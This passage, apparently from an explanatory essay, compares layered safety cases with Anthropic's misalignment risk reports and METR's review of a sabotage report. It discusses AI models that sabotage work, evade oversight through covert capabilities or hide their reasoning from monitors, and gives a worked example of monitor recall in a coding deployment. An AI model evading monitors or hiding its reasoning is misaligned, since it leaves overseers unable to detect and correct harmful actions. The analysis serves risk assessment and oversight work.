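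According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report extends this structure with pathways through other AI developers and governments. It also separates misalignment that appears across a wide range of inputs from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. A broad assessment of the model should reveal the first kind, but the second is easier to miss, and Anthropic's arguments against it are weaker. Testing the model on the tasks people actually give it would help most with the second kind.

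These reports still differ from the layered approach. Their pathways are routes to catastrophe, so they cover ordinary coding work only where it could contribute to one. The April report excludes honest mistakes, which are the main hazard for the health assistant, so it doesn't need a confidence threshold. A safety case also has to argue that the risk is low enough, whereas Anthropic chose the title "risk report" for its 2025 pilot to make clear that it wasn't claiming to have reached a predetermined level of risk.

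Outside review has found weaknesses too. METR (2026) considered several sub-claims in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company that adopts a model on the day of its release has no such record to rely on.

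Both layers also assume that the model lacks strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. The central claim of the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have such capabilities. If that is wrong, developers may underestimate how often a model misbehaves and overestimate how often monitors catch it. In the coding example, suppose the true rate of harmful changes is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the monitor's recall is 80% instead of 92%. Either error alone would roughly double the number of undetected changes, to about two a year, and both together would raise it to almost five.

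The two kinds of case should therefore lapse differently. If the monitor misses a dangerous answer about a medicine, the company has to suspend and retest the health assistant, but the coding agent can keep working. If the developer discovers that the model has been hiding its reasoning from monitors, every task-level case that relies on that model lapses at once, even for tasks where nobody has seen a failure.
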